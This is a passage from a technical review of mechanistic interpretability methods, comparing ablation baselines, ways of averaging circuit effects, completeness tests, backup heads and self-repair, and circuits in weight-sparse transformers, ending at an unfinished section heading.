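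*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports accuracy for eight models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families when every edge carries activations from a corrupted prompt. Chance is 50% on both tasks discussed here. On IOI, accuracy was between 48.5% and 55.5%. The corrupted IOI prompts contain three different names, so they favour neither answer. On subject–verb agreement, accuracy was only 15% to 37.5%. The corrupted prompts for that task switch the subject between singular and plural, so the verb that is wrong for the original prompt is correct for the corrupted one.

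Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on agreement and a circuit has 65%. If the fully ablated model has 17% accuracy, as in GPT-2 small, the circuit's normalised score is 0.48/0.63, or 0.76. If another baseline left the fully ablated model at chance accuracy, 50%, the same circuit accuracy would give 0.15/0.30, or 0.50. Normalised scores are therefore comparable within a benchmark that uses one baseline throughout, but not between papers that use different baselines.

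### Re-tests that agree

Some recent studies that repeated their ablations with another baseline reached nearly the same conclusions. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* studies off-by-one addition and finds that zero ablation, mean ablation and a different replacement for each input all removed the extra step. With the input-specific replacements, it reports that ablating six heads cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 86% to 0%, while ablating six random heads had little effect.

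In a more detailed comparison, Li and Subramani tested whether ablating a task's circuit harms that task more than ablating another task's circuit does. They ran every test with both zero and position-wise mean ablation across six tasks and five models, which gave 180 pairs of accuracy losses for each way of building circuits.

The researchers report two summary measures. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a matched random set, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is the extra accuracy lost, in percentage points, by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's. The table gives the averages of both measures, separately for circuits made of heads and MLPs and for circuits made of neurons. The researchers built each kind with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

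| Circuits | Correlation of accuracy losses | Necessity: zero, mean | Specificity gap: zero, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.97 | 0.56, 0.59 | 0.7, 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.97 | 0.11, 0.14 | 5.4, 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.86 | 0.49, 0.49 | 29.4, 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.80 | 0.50, 0.45 | 26.8, 30.7 |

The main conclusion, that neuron circuits are task-specific but circuits of heads and MLPs are not, does not depend on the baseline. Individual results change more with the baseline than the averages do. For RelP neuron circuits, necessity fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the instruction-tuned version.

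A correlation of 0.97 can also make the baselines look more alike than they are, since it doesn't change if one does more damage by a constant amount or factor. Some of the agreement may reflect how destructive the ablations are. In the Gemma 2 models, over 90% of the nodes in the EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLPs are MLPs, and ablating most of a model's MLPs probably leaves it unable to do the task with either baseline.

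Li and Subramani changed the baseline only when testing their circuits, so we can't tell from their comparison whether a search with mean ablation would have found the same ones. Their results do show that the choice of search method can change the circuit a lot. Given the same pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, EAP-IG and RelP found circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined nodes. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

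### Re-tests that conflict

The results in *Circuit Condensation* are much less stable. Senthil Kumar's method shrinks circuits by repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring edges and training a small set of added weights so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output. During this process, the removed edges carry activations from the corrupted prompt. The resulting circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified model in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

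With counterfactual patching, the final docstring circuits in Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B had 97–100% accuracy. Senthil Kumar also used mean ablation to test docstring circuits of fixed sizes. Accuracy was 0% for the 64-edge circuit in Gemma 3 1B and the 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 3B, but 92% for the 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 1B.

Training can't fully explain this sensitivity, because circuits from the unmodified models, matched for accuracy, were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of their edges was missing. It may still contribute, since the added weights were trained with activations from corrupted prompts in the removed edges and could well fail with anything else.

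In a smaller experiment posted on a forum, an independent researcher found a conflict with only one head ablated. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and chose a feature that responds when a token or phrase occurs a second time. To find which head drives the feature, the researcher ablated heads in the same layer one at a time on 2,000 sequences, each containing a repeated token.

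| Head ablated | Change in the feature, zero | Change in the feature, mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 appears to be the main source of the feature under zero ablation, but mean-ablating any of the four heads doesn't lower the feature at all. The researcher's explanation is that the head never outputs zero, so setting its output to zero disturbs later computation. The mean may also have preserved the information the feature depends on. Every sequence contained a repetition, so the mean might still indicate repetition, especially if it was taken at the repeated token's position. Using a mean over sequences without repetition would help distinguish these explanations.

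The baselines agreed about a different feature, which fell by about 30% with either one when the researcher ablated head 6. These results come from one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single training run of the autoencoder. They show that a claim about one head can depend on the baseline, but not how often this happens.

### What predicts disagreement?

Senthil Kumar suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the baseline as more of the graph's edges are ablated. Measured against the head-level graphs in the main experiments, the two docstring circuits that failed with mean ablation left out 98.2% and 97.5% of the edges, while the one that succeeded left out 94.3%. Among circuits from unmodified models, those that worked with other baselines generally kept most of the graph.

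There is a simple reason to expect this pattern. Suppose a researcher cuts many edges into a node *v* and compares two baselines, $b_u$ and $b'_u$, for each earlier node *u*. If the signals on the intact edges are the same in both tests, the inputs to *v* differ by

$$\sum_{u\,:\,\text{edge cut}} (b_u - b'_u).$$

For zero and mean ablation, this difference is the sum of the ablated nodes' means, up to its sign. If 100 of these means have length 1, the inputs differ by a vector of length 10 when the means are perpendicular to each other, and of length 100 when they all point in the same direction. Differences that are harmless for one edge can therefore add up and outweigh the signal from the few edges that remain. Nodes inside the circuit may then produce different outputs and pass the difference on.

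The share of edges can't be the only factor, since the forum experiment found a conflict with one head. The neuron circuits in Li and Subramani's study also show the opposite trend. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG neuron circuits contained an average of 2,242 neurons, about 0.9% of the total, while circuits of heads and MLPs contained roughly a tenth of the nodes. Yet across the five models, zero and mean ablation agreed less closely for neurons than for heads and MLPs.

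The difference between zero and mean ablation also depends on the size of a component's average output. If the average is close to zero, the two methods substitute nearly the same value, however many components the researcher ablates. If it is large and later layers depend on it, ablating even one component may give different results under the two methods. A researcher can check the size of each mean before running any ablation by comparing its length with the typical deviation from it.

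Agreement between baselines also seems to depend on which components are ablated. Li and Subramani and *Function Induction and Task Generalization* ablated the components they thought necessary and found that baselines broadly agreed. The large conflicts in Miller and colleagues' and Senthil Kumar's experiments came from ablating everything outside the circuit. Ablating the sports circuit gave the same answer with either baseline, but ablating everything outside it in the same model did not. A baseline can break a behaviour just by removing something essential, but the behaviour survives only if the whole remaining computation still works with the substituted values.

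These factors are hard to separate in the existing results because a small circuit has a large complement. A direct test would take one circuit and ablate randomly chosen parts of its complement, from 10% up to all of it, with several baselines. If the gap between the baselines' scores grew steadily with the share ablated, the number of ablated edges would be the main cause. If the gap instead appeared suddenly whenever certain components were ablated, that would suggest a few large averages were responsible.

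## Does importance averaged over a dataset hold for each input?

Ablation studies usually average twice. Mean ablation averages activations over the reference inputs to get a baseline, and the researcher then averages the effects of the ablation over the test prompts. If $m(x)$ is the intact model's score on prompt *x* and $m_{\setminus A}(x)$ is its score with component *A* ablated, the effect on that prompt is

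$$d_A(x) = m(x) - m_{\setminus A}(x).$$

A component whose average effect is close to zero may never matter, or it may help on some prompts and do equal harm on others.

### Means, medians and absolute values

Effects can cancel across prompts, just as edge scores can cancel across token positions. The table gives invented effects for three components on five prompts.

| Component | Effects | Mean | Mean absolute value | Median | Largest |
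|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 0, −2, −2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 on every prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Component A looks irrelevant by the mean but ranks first by the mean absolute value. Ranking by the median favours B, which always helps a little, and hides the importance of C, which matters a great deal on one prompt in five.

Averaging absolute values keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also makes noise look like importance. If a component's effects are pure noise, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, their mean approaches zero as the researcher adds prompts, but their mean absolute value stays at about 0.8σ. A researcher who ranks components by absolute value therefore needs to compare them with components known to be irrelevant.

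An edge's effect can vary a lot between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching each edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. On the greater-than task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. If the effects were normally distributed, the effect of such an edge would have the opposite sign from its mean on about 2% of prompts. When EAP was used to estimate the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which would raise that share above 16%, though part of that variation is error in the estimates.

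### Two ways to average a percentage

The order of averaging also affects faithfulness. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2.

- The ratio of averages is (3 + 2)/(4 + 1), or 100%.
- The average of ratios is (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%.

The circuit looks perfect by the first calculation, yet it doesn't match the model on either prompt. If *M* is the model's logit difference on a prompt and *r* is the fraction the circuit recovers, the two calculations are related by

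$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[M r]}{\mathbb{E}[M]} = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M, r)}{\mathbb{E}[M]}.$$

The ratio of averages, on the left, gives more weight to prompts where the model scores the right name far above the wrong one, while the average of ratios weights every prompt equally.

The IOI circuit's 87% is a ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues calculated the average of ratios, which is substantially higher. The covariance between the percentage recovered on each input and the full model's preference must therefore be negative, meaning that the circuit tends to recover a larger percentage where that preference is weak.

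A few prompts can produce much of this difference. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000% of the model's logit difference, and one such prompt in a hundred adds 200 percentage points to the average. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The ratio of averages is much less sensitive to such outliers, a good reason to prefer it as a single summary.

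The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, reached about 50 percentage points, so outliers don't explain all of the spread. Scores were also systematically higher when the indirect object came second ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to") than when it came first. On the docstring task, the probability the circuit gave to the right answer varied just as widely. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance, since a circuit with high variance may match the model on average only because very high and very low scores balance out.

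The average is defensible if the aim is to explain why the model usually succeeds. Suppose a component slightly raises or lowers the logit difference depending on which place the sentence mentions. A circuit without it would match individual prompts less closely but could still correctly explain how the model chooses the name. This defence doesn't cover the difference between the two name orders, because handling that order is part of the circuit's task.

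### False explanations that pass on average

Cancellation can also lead researchers to accept a false explanation when they use causal scrubbing. They replace activations with others that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct, and commonly check whether the average loss changes.

Suppose a model receives two random bits and should output 1 if they differ. It always outputs the first bit instead, so it is wrong half the time. A false explanation claims that the model uses only the second bit. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same second bit. The first bit is then random, and so is the output. A random output is also wrong half the time, so the average loss stays the same and the explanation passes the test.

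The same can happen with a model that does better than chance. Suppose the task is to add up a list whose last entry is +1 or −1, equally often, and the model's answer is always 2 too high. The explanation that the model ignores the last entry is false, but replacing that entry at random leaves the average error at 2, because the error stays at 2 in half of all cases, falls to 0 in a quarter and rises to 4 in the other quarter.

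Both examples depend on the model making mistakes, because changing an answer can improve it only if it was wrong. Comparing the altered model with the intact model, instead of with the correct answers, reveals the flaws in both explanations. In the second example, the output changes by 1 on average. KL divergence from the intact model has the same advantage, because it is never negative, so differences on separate prompts can't cancel out.

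### The worst prompts

Even an average KL divergence can hide rare failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures in three circuits that researchers had found by hand. It paired each of 1,000 test prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, and measured the divergence for each of the million pairs. A second test used only matched pairs, which for IOI have the same place and object.

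| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With matched pairs, the IOI circuit's worst divergence is 15 times its average. The prompts with the largest divergences are ordinary. In one, Brandon and Rachel have fun at the garden, and Rachel gives a kiss to someone. The full model predicts "Brandon", but the circuit predicts "Rachel". The circuit repeats the giver's name in all ten of the worst matched cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list.

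Seven of those ten prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset has eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The proposed IOI mechanism gives the object no role, so it would be incomplete if such components exist. Their paper does not identify any.

The replacement prompt can also cause a failure. In three of the ten IOI cases, the replacement happened to contain the giver's name. Seven of the ten worst unmatched docstring cases used the same replacement, a function with a parameter called "file". In those cases, the circuit usually predicted "file" even though the test prompt didn't contain it. Mean ablation would avoid these unlucky pairings because it uses the same baseline for every prompt from a template. The remaining failures would be easier to attribute to the test prompts.

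A worst-case test needs enough data to find the bad cases. If a circuit fails on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and a sample needs about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a similar result for percentiles. To get an upper bound on the 99th percentile, a researcher can sort the sampled divergences from lowest to highest and take the value 99.5% of the way up the list. With 1,049 independent samples, this value is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. No finite sample can guarantee an upper bound on the maximum in this way.

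### When the prompts change slightly

All these tests use prompts from the circuit's own task. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a few words to IOI prompts so that both names occur twice. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary is happy, and John gives someone a drink. A mechanism that rules out any repeated name should fail on these prompts. The researchers also tried prompts in which "Mary" occurs three times.

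| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The first two columns of scores are average logit differences. The full model scores lower on the new prompts, but the circuit does not, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to mean ablation. The circuit includes the heads that detect repetition only at the second "John". The test replaces their outputs at other tokens with means, so the circuit cannot detect that "Mary" is also repeated, and it rules out "John" every time. One head that splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model attends mainly to "John" in the circuit.

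The ablation therefore supplies part of the answer. Researchers can't detect this by averaging over any number of the original IOI prompts, because each prompt repeats only one name. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the new prompts, they found all the same nodes, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The model seems to reuse the same components, with extra connections from the added tokens.

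### Does a search find the same circuit again?

A search that ranks edges by their average effect can return a different circuit if the prompts change. Méloux and colleagues tested this with bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out. They ran EAP-IG on 100 such datasets for each of three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

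Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. The index averaged 0.56, meaning that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, and the index averaged 0.80. They tentatively propose an index of 0.8 under bootstrap resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

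How the search combines scores across prompts can matter as much as the prompts themselves. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, summing each edge's scores gave a circuit of 7 edges and taking their median gave one of 6, and the two circuits shared only 2 edges. On subject–verb agreement, however, all 21 edges of the median circuit were among the 25 found with sums.

The IOI result is weaker evidence of instability than it looks. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither explains the behaviour well. Small differences also lower the Jaccard index sharply when circuits are very small. Two 6-edge circuits that share 5 edges have an index of only 5/7, or 0.71. Larger, faithful circuits would give a fairer test of the method.

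### Families of prompts

Some of the variation between prompts follows a pattern. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method uses one ordinary run of the model and no baseline. For each attention head, they look for the earlier outputs that make the head attend to a particular token and the direction in the residual stream that carries each signal.

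In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed more groups, which followed the wording of the templates. An average over a dataset that mixes these prompts would combine several patterns of communication and might not describe any of them.

The two groups in GPT-2 small share many components, including a head in layer 9 that copies the name to the output, but this head receives markedly different signals in each group. When the indirect object comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the layer 9 head uses more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive.

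This may be why Miller and colleagues found different faithfulness for the two name orders, though neither study tests the connection. Franco and colleagues didn't check whether a circuit from one group works on prompts from the other. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much the differences affect the model's performance.

### Circuits for rare and common tokens

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran this kind of transfer test on circuits for rare and common tokens. Each prompt contains five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target by copying it from earlier in the prompt. The study divided the vocabulary into bands by how often each token occurs in the models' training data. All the tokens in a prompt came from one band, so the task stayed the same across bands while token frequency changed.

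The researchers used four frequency bands and a control set sampled in proportion to frequency. They drew three datasets for each and ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They call their baseline resample ablation, but the replacement activations came from a paired prompt with the repeated tokens replaced, so it is a form of counterfactual patching.

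The circuits differed slightly by band. Two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.39 to 0.79, depending on the model, and the average was 0.01 to 0.03 lower for circuits from different bands. This gap was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens were also bigger.

To test whether the extra edges were specialised for their band, the researchers started with a core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. The gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band, whereas specialised edges would have helped their own band much more. Edges found in at least three conditions closed nearly all of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters.

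Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands had 92% accuracy on the more common tokens, but circuits from the two more common bands had 72% on the rarer ones. The study attributes this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rare tokens.

A control experiment makes the result more convincing by showing that the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as the ones tested. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. The same search found circuits with little overlap between the rules (a Jaccard index of 0.21, against 0.79 within a rule), and the edges specific to one rule gave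 no benefit on the other.

Each band's own edges still had a small advantage, which the researchers checked with two other baselines. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points, first on the edges' own band and then on the other bands.

| Model | Paired prompts | Position-wise mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 12.2, 9.9 | 11.5, 9.9 | −11.5, −12.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 30.4, 28.2 | 40.1, 38.6 | 12.7, 12.7 |
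| Pythia-410m | 45.0, 43.4 | 36.1, 29.3 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| Pythia-1b | 51.3, 48.5 | 42.7, 35.8 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 75.6, 73.3 | 14.1, 9.3 | 0.4, 0.3 |

As noted earlier, the advantage was significant only with paired prompts, and the study concludes that it is probably a product of that baseline.

The table gives only weak support for that conclusion. In the three largest models, the estimated advantage is 4.8 to 6.9 points with the mean, more than twice as large as with paired prompts. It is also larger relative to the spread of the results, since the difference divided by the standard deviation (Cohen's *d*) is 0.39 to 0.56 with the mean and 0.16 to 0.26 with paired prompts. The lack of significance therefore doesn't show that the advantage has disappeared. Zero ablation can't show whether it has in those models either, because it leaves the circuits close to chance accuracy and no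 edges help any band. The table supports the broader finding more strongly, because most of the gain still transfers between bands with the mean, from 66% in the largest model to 96% in Pythia-160m.

A smaller repetition on subject–verb agreement also found that circuits differ in structure but transfer well. With paired prompts, only Pythia-410m showed a significant advantage, of 1.9 points, for a circuit's own band. With the mean or zeros, no model showed a significant advantage. When the researchers compared the baselines directly, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show the original advantage to be an artefact, and the same caution applies to its copying results.

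## Does a circuit that passes under mean ablation describe what the model does?

A circuit that matches the full model on every prompt may still describe only part of the model's computation. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit shows that the circuit can do the task while those other components are held constant, but the intact model may do the task differently.

### Two circuits joined by OR

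Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that contains two identical but separate circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and gives the right answer if either one works. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when at least one circuit is running and 0 when neither is. Ablating everything outside *C*₁ leaves the logit difference at 4, so *C*₁ is perfectly faithful, although it is only half of the mechanism.

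Wang and colleagues therefore add a second criterion, completeness. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference with everything outside *C* mean-ablated. For any set *K* of nodes in the circuit, they ablate *K* in both the circuit and the full model and compare the results. The incompleteness score is

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|,$$

and a complete circuit has a low score for every choice of *K*. If *K* is empty, the score is just the gap between the circuit and the model. In the OR example, let *K* be the whole of *C*₁. The circuit then scores 0, but the full model still scores 4 because *C*₂ is running, so the incompleteness score is 4.

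A third criterion, minimality, guards against the opposite mistake of including nodes that do nothing. A node *v* passes if there is some set *K* of other circuit nodes for which

$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

is large. The set *K* matters because of redundancy. If the proposed circuit contains both *C*₁ and *C*₂, ablating one node of *C*₁ changes nothing. Once *C*₂ has gone, ablating the same node takes the score from 4 to 0.

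### The tests on IOI

The IOI circuit has 26 heads, which give about 67 million possible sets *K*, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. They drew some sets at random, used each class of heads as a set (for example, all the heads that copy the name to the output), and built others with a greedy search that added one node at a time to maximize the incompleteness score.

The random sets and the classes all scored low. The greedy search found sets that scored as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the heads had in common.

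The circuit is therefore not complete by their own definition, which requires it to agree with the model on every set. The greedy search looked for the worst case, so its result is weak evidence of how often the circuit and the model differ. The search also weakens the case for preferring this circuit to the simpler one that left out several groups of heads, since it found similarly high scores for both.

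The circuit did better on minimality. For every node, Wang and colleagues found a set *K* that gave a score of at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is a low threshold, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues added the completeness criterion because ablating the three main name-copying heads (name movers) surprisingly reduced the logit difference by only 5%. After this ablation, they looked for heads that directly affected the output and selected the eight with the greatest influence as backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers even in the intact model. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mainly copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect that training with dropout made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not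 test this.

This kind of self-repair can happen in at least three ways. A backup component can perform the ablated component's function, or a component that normally opposes the ablated one can stop doing so. The model also rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, so if an ablation reduces the stream's norm, the rescaling amplifies what remains.

Self-repair can make single components look less important than they are in two ways. When a component is ablated, others make up for it, which hides part of its effect. When a backup is ablated, the original is still working, so the backup looks unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures both effects on IOI prompts from one template. Zero-ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze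 the backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that they couldn't compensate, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. This brought the total loss to about 0.85, three times the loss under ordinary ablation.

Self-repair can also make a circuit that the model normally relies on look unnecessary. When a researcher ablates the circuit, backups in the complement can compensate for the loss. They can't do so in the test that ablates the complement, because that test ablates them too.

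### Co-ablation

A backup can be completely invisible in the intact model. Let *q* be 1 if the main component is working and 0 if it has been ablated, let *b* be the backup's output, and suppose the model's output is

$$y = q + (1 - q)\,b.$$

When *q* = 1, the output is 1 regardless of *b*. Ablating the backup then has no effect, and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero, so neither ablation nor attribution patching can distinguish the backup from a component that does nothing. When *q* = 0, the output is *b*, so it depends entirely on the backup.

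*Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore measures each component twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating a chosen set *S* of main components. If $y_K$ is the vector of logits with the set *K* ablated, the score of a candidate *u* is

$$\mathcal{E}\left(y_S - y_{S \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(y_\varnothing - y_{\{u\}}\right).$$

The measure $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change in logits across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. It ignores changes that raise or lower every logit equally. A backup gets a high score because its effect grows when *S* is missing. A component that is equally important with or without *S* gets a score of about zero.

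The researchers took the three name movers as *S* and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. They scored each ranking by how well it placed Wang and colleagues' eight backups above the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then repeated the test with four baselines.

| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
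| Co-ablation | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The means here are averages over all token positions. For the resampled and Gaussian baselines, the researchers drew one value per head and used it in both conditions, so that differences between draws couldn't affect the comparison. The mean does best in both rows, but ablating the name movers first matters far more than changing the baseline. Ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage brought the score down to about 0.40 (with zero ablation), so the method's results depend on which heads are removed and not on damage in general.

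The method is less exact than a score of 0.94 can suggest, since only four of the eight top-ranked heads are on Wang and colleagues' list. The other four may not all be errors. Freezing the top eight after ablating the name movers removed 0.90 of the logit difference, compared with 0.57 for freezing the listed backups, so the list probably omits some heads that contribute to the repair.

The researchers also checked whether the new heads made a circuit more complete. They ablated the name movers in both the circuit and the full model, then compared how much the logit difference fell in each. The gap between the two drops was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the circuit with the listed backups and 0.24 for the circuit with the top eight heads from co-ablation. Adding random heads didn't narrow the gap, which was 0.50. This tests completeness for only one set *K*, so the 0.24 isn't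 comparable with the 3.09 from the greedy search.

Evidence from other models is positive but more limited. In eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, the heads the method selected completed circuits for repeating a sequence better than random heads did. In five of the eight, they also beat a harder control, the next most typical heads of the same kind. The method's scores agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on several kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

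### Do backups switch on, or were they always active?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) describes counterweights that oppose the main component even in the intact model, which casts doubt on the idea that backups are dormant. To test whether this opposition explains self-repair, the researchers varied the main component's signal gradually instead of only removing it.

They take two prompts with opposite answers and call the component's activations on them *a* and *a*′. If *m* is the midpoint and Δ = *a*′ − *a*, then setting the activation to a value *v* gives the dose

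$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose is 1 at the component's own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the value from the other prompt. Suppose the component's own value is 3 and the value from the other prompt is 1. Setting the activation to the mean, 2, gives a dose of 0, but setting it to zero gives a dose of −2. Zero ablation therefore replaces the signal with the opposite one at twice the strength, rather than removing it.

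Mean ablation isn't reliably neutral either. For the two name movers studied in GPT-2 small, the median dose was close to 0. But the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for one name mover and 8% for the other, because a small difference between the two activations makes the dose large.

If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat until the signal had nearly gone and then rise. The researchers instead propose a straight line,

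$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is the contribution of component *r* to the right answer. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component helps more as the main signal gets weaker. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

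On IOI, the researchers could test ten heads in the last two layers. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes, and five of those were backups on Wang and colleagues' list. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that normally lowers the correct name's score, while the steepest for any backup was −0.13. Much of the apparent repair may therefore come from that head no longer lowering the score, and less from backups taking over.

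The evidence for a standing response is good, but it doesn't establish that the response is linear. The held-out doses all lay between doses used for the fit, and on the true-or-false task a curve predicted them better than a line did. Two of the listed backups showed no measurable slope. The paper also allows that some components might switch on only after an ablation.

A complete circuit should include a head that always responds to the name movers, because that head is part of the model's normal computation. But a head that does nothing until a researcher damages the model can defensibly be left out of an account of how the intact model works. Wang and colleagues' completeness test penalises both omissions equally.

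### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Redundancy and overlap make ordinary transformers hard to test. Gao and colleagues tried to avoid much of this difficulty by training models whose parts are barely connected, and their work is the fullest recent test of mean ablation. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that this guarantees sparse interactions between components, at a "terrible cost" in training. Gao and colleagues estimate that training such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability.

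Each of their nodes is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. For each of their 20 tasks, they trained a mask that keeps some nodes and mean-ablates the rest, to minimise both the task loss and the number of nodes kept. They then took the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of 86%.

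At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits in ordinary models. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

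Keeping only such a circuit preserved performance on the task, and ablating it severely damaged performance, so the circuit was sufficient and necessary. But before scoring a circuit, Gao and colleagues rescaled and shifted its final logits to fit the task, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled. This can make a circuit's confidence look closer to the model's than it is.

Their most convincing evidence comes from testing a circuit's predictions on the full model, which requires no ablation. The circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If the full model works the same way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar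 ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors, as expected from the circuit.

Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which would add two conditions:

- If the explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, exchanging them should not affect performance.
- The circuit should also work with resample ablation over the pretraining text, and not only with mean ablation.

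Their circuits meet the first condition on some tasks but not others. They tested a version of this condition by restricting every node to two values. This often worked, though some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate. They found that meeting the second condition was much harder than passing under mean ablation.

### Drori's replication

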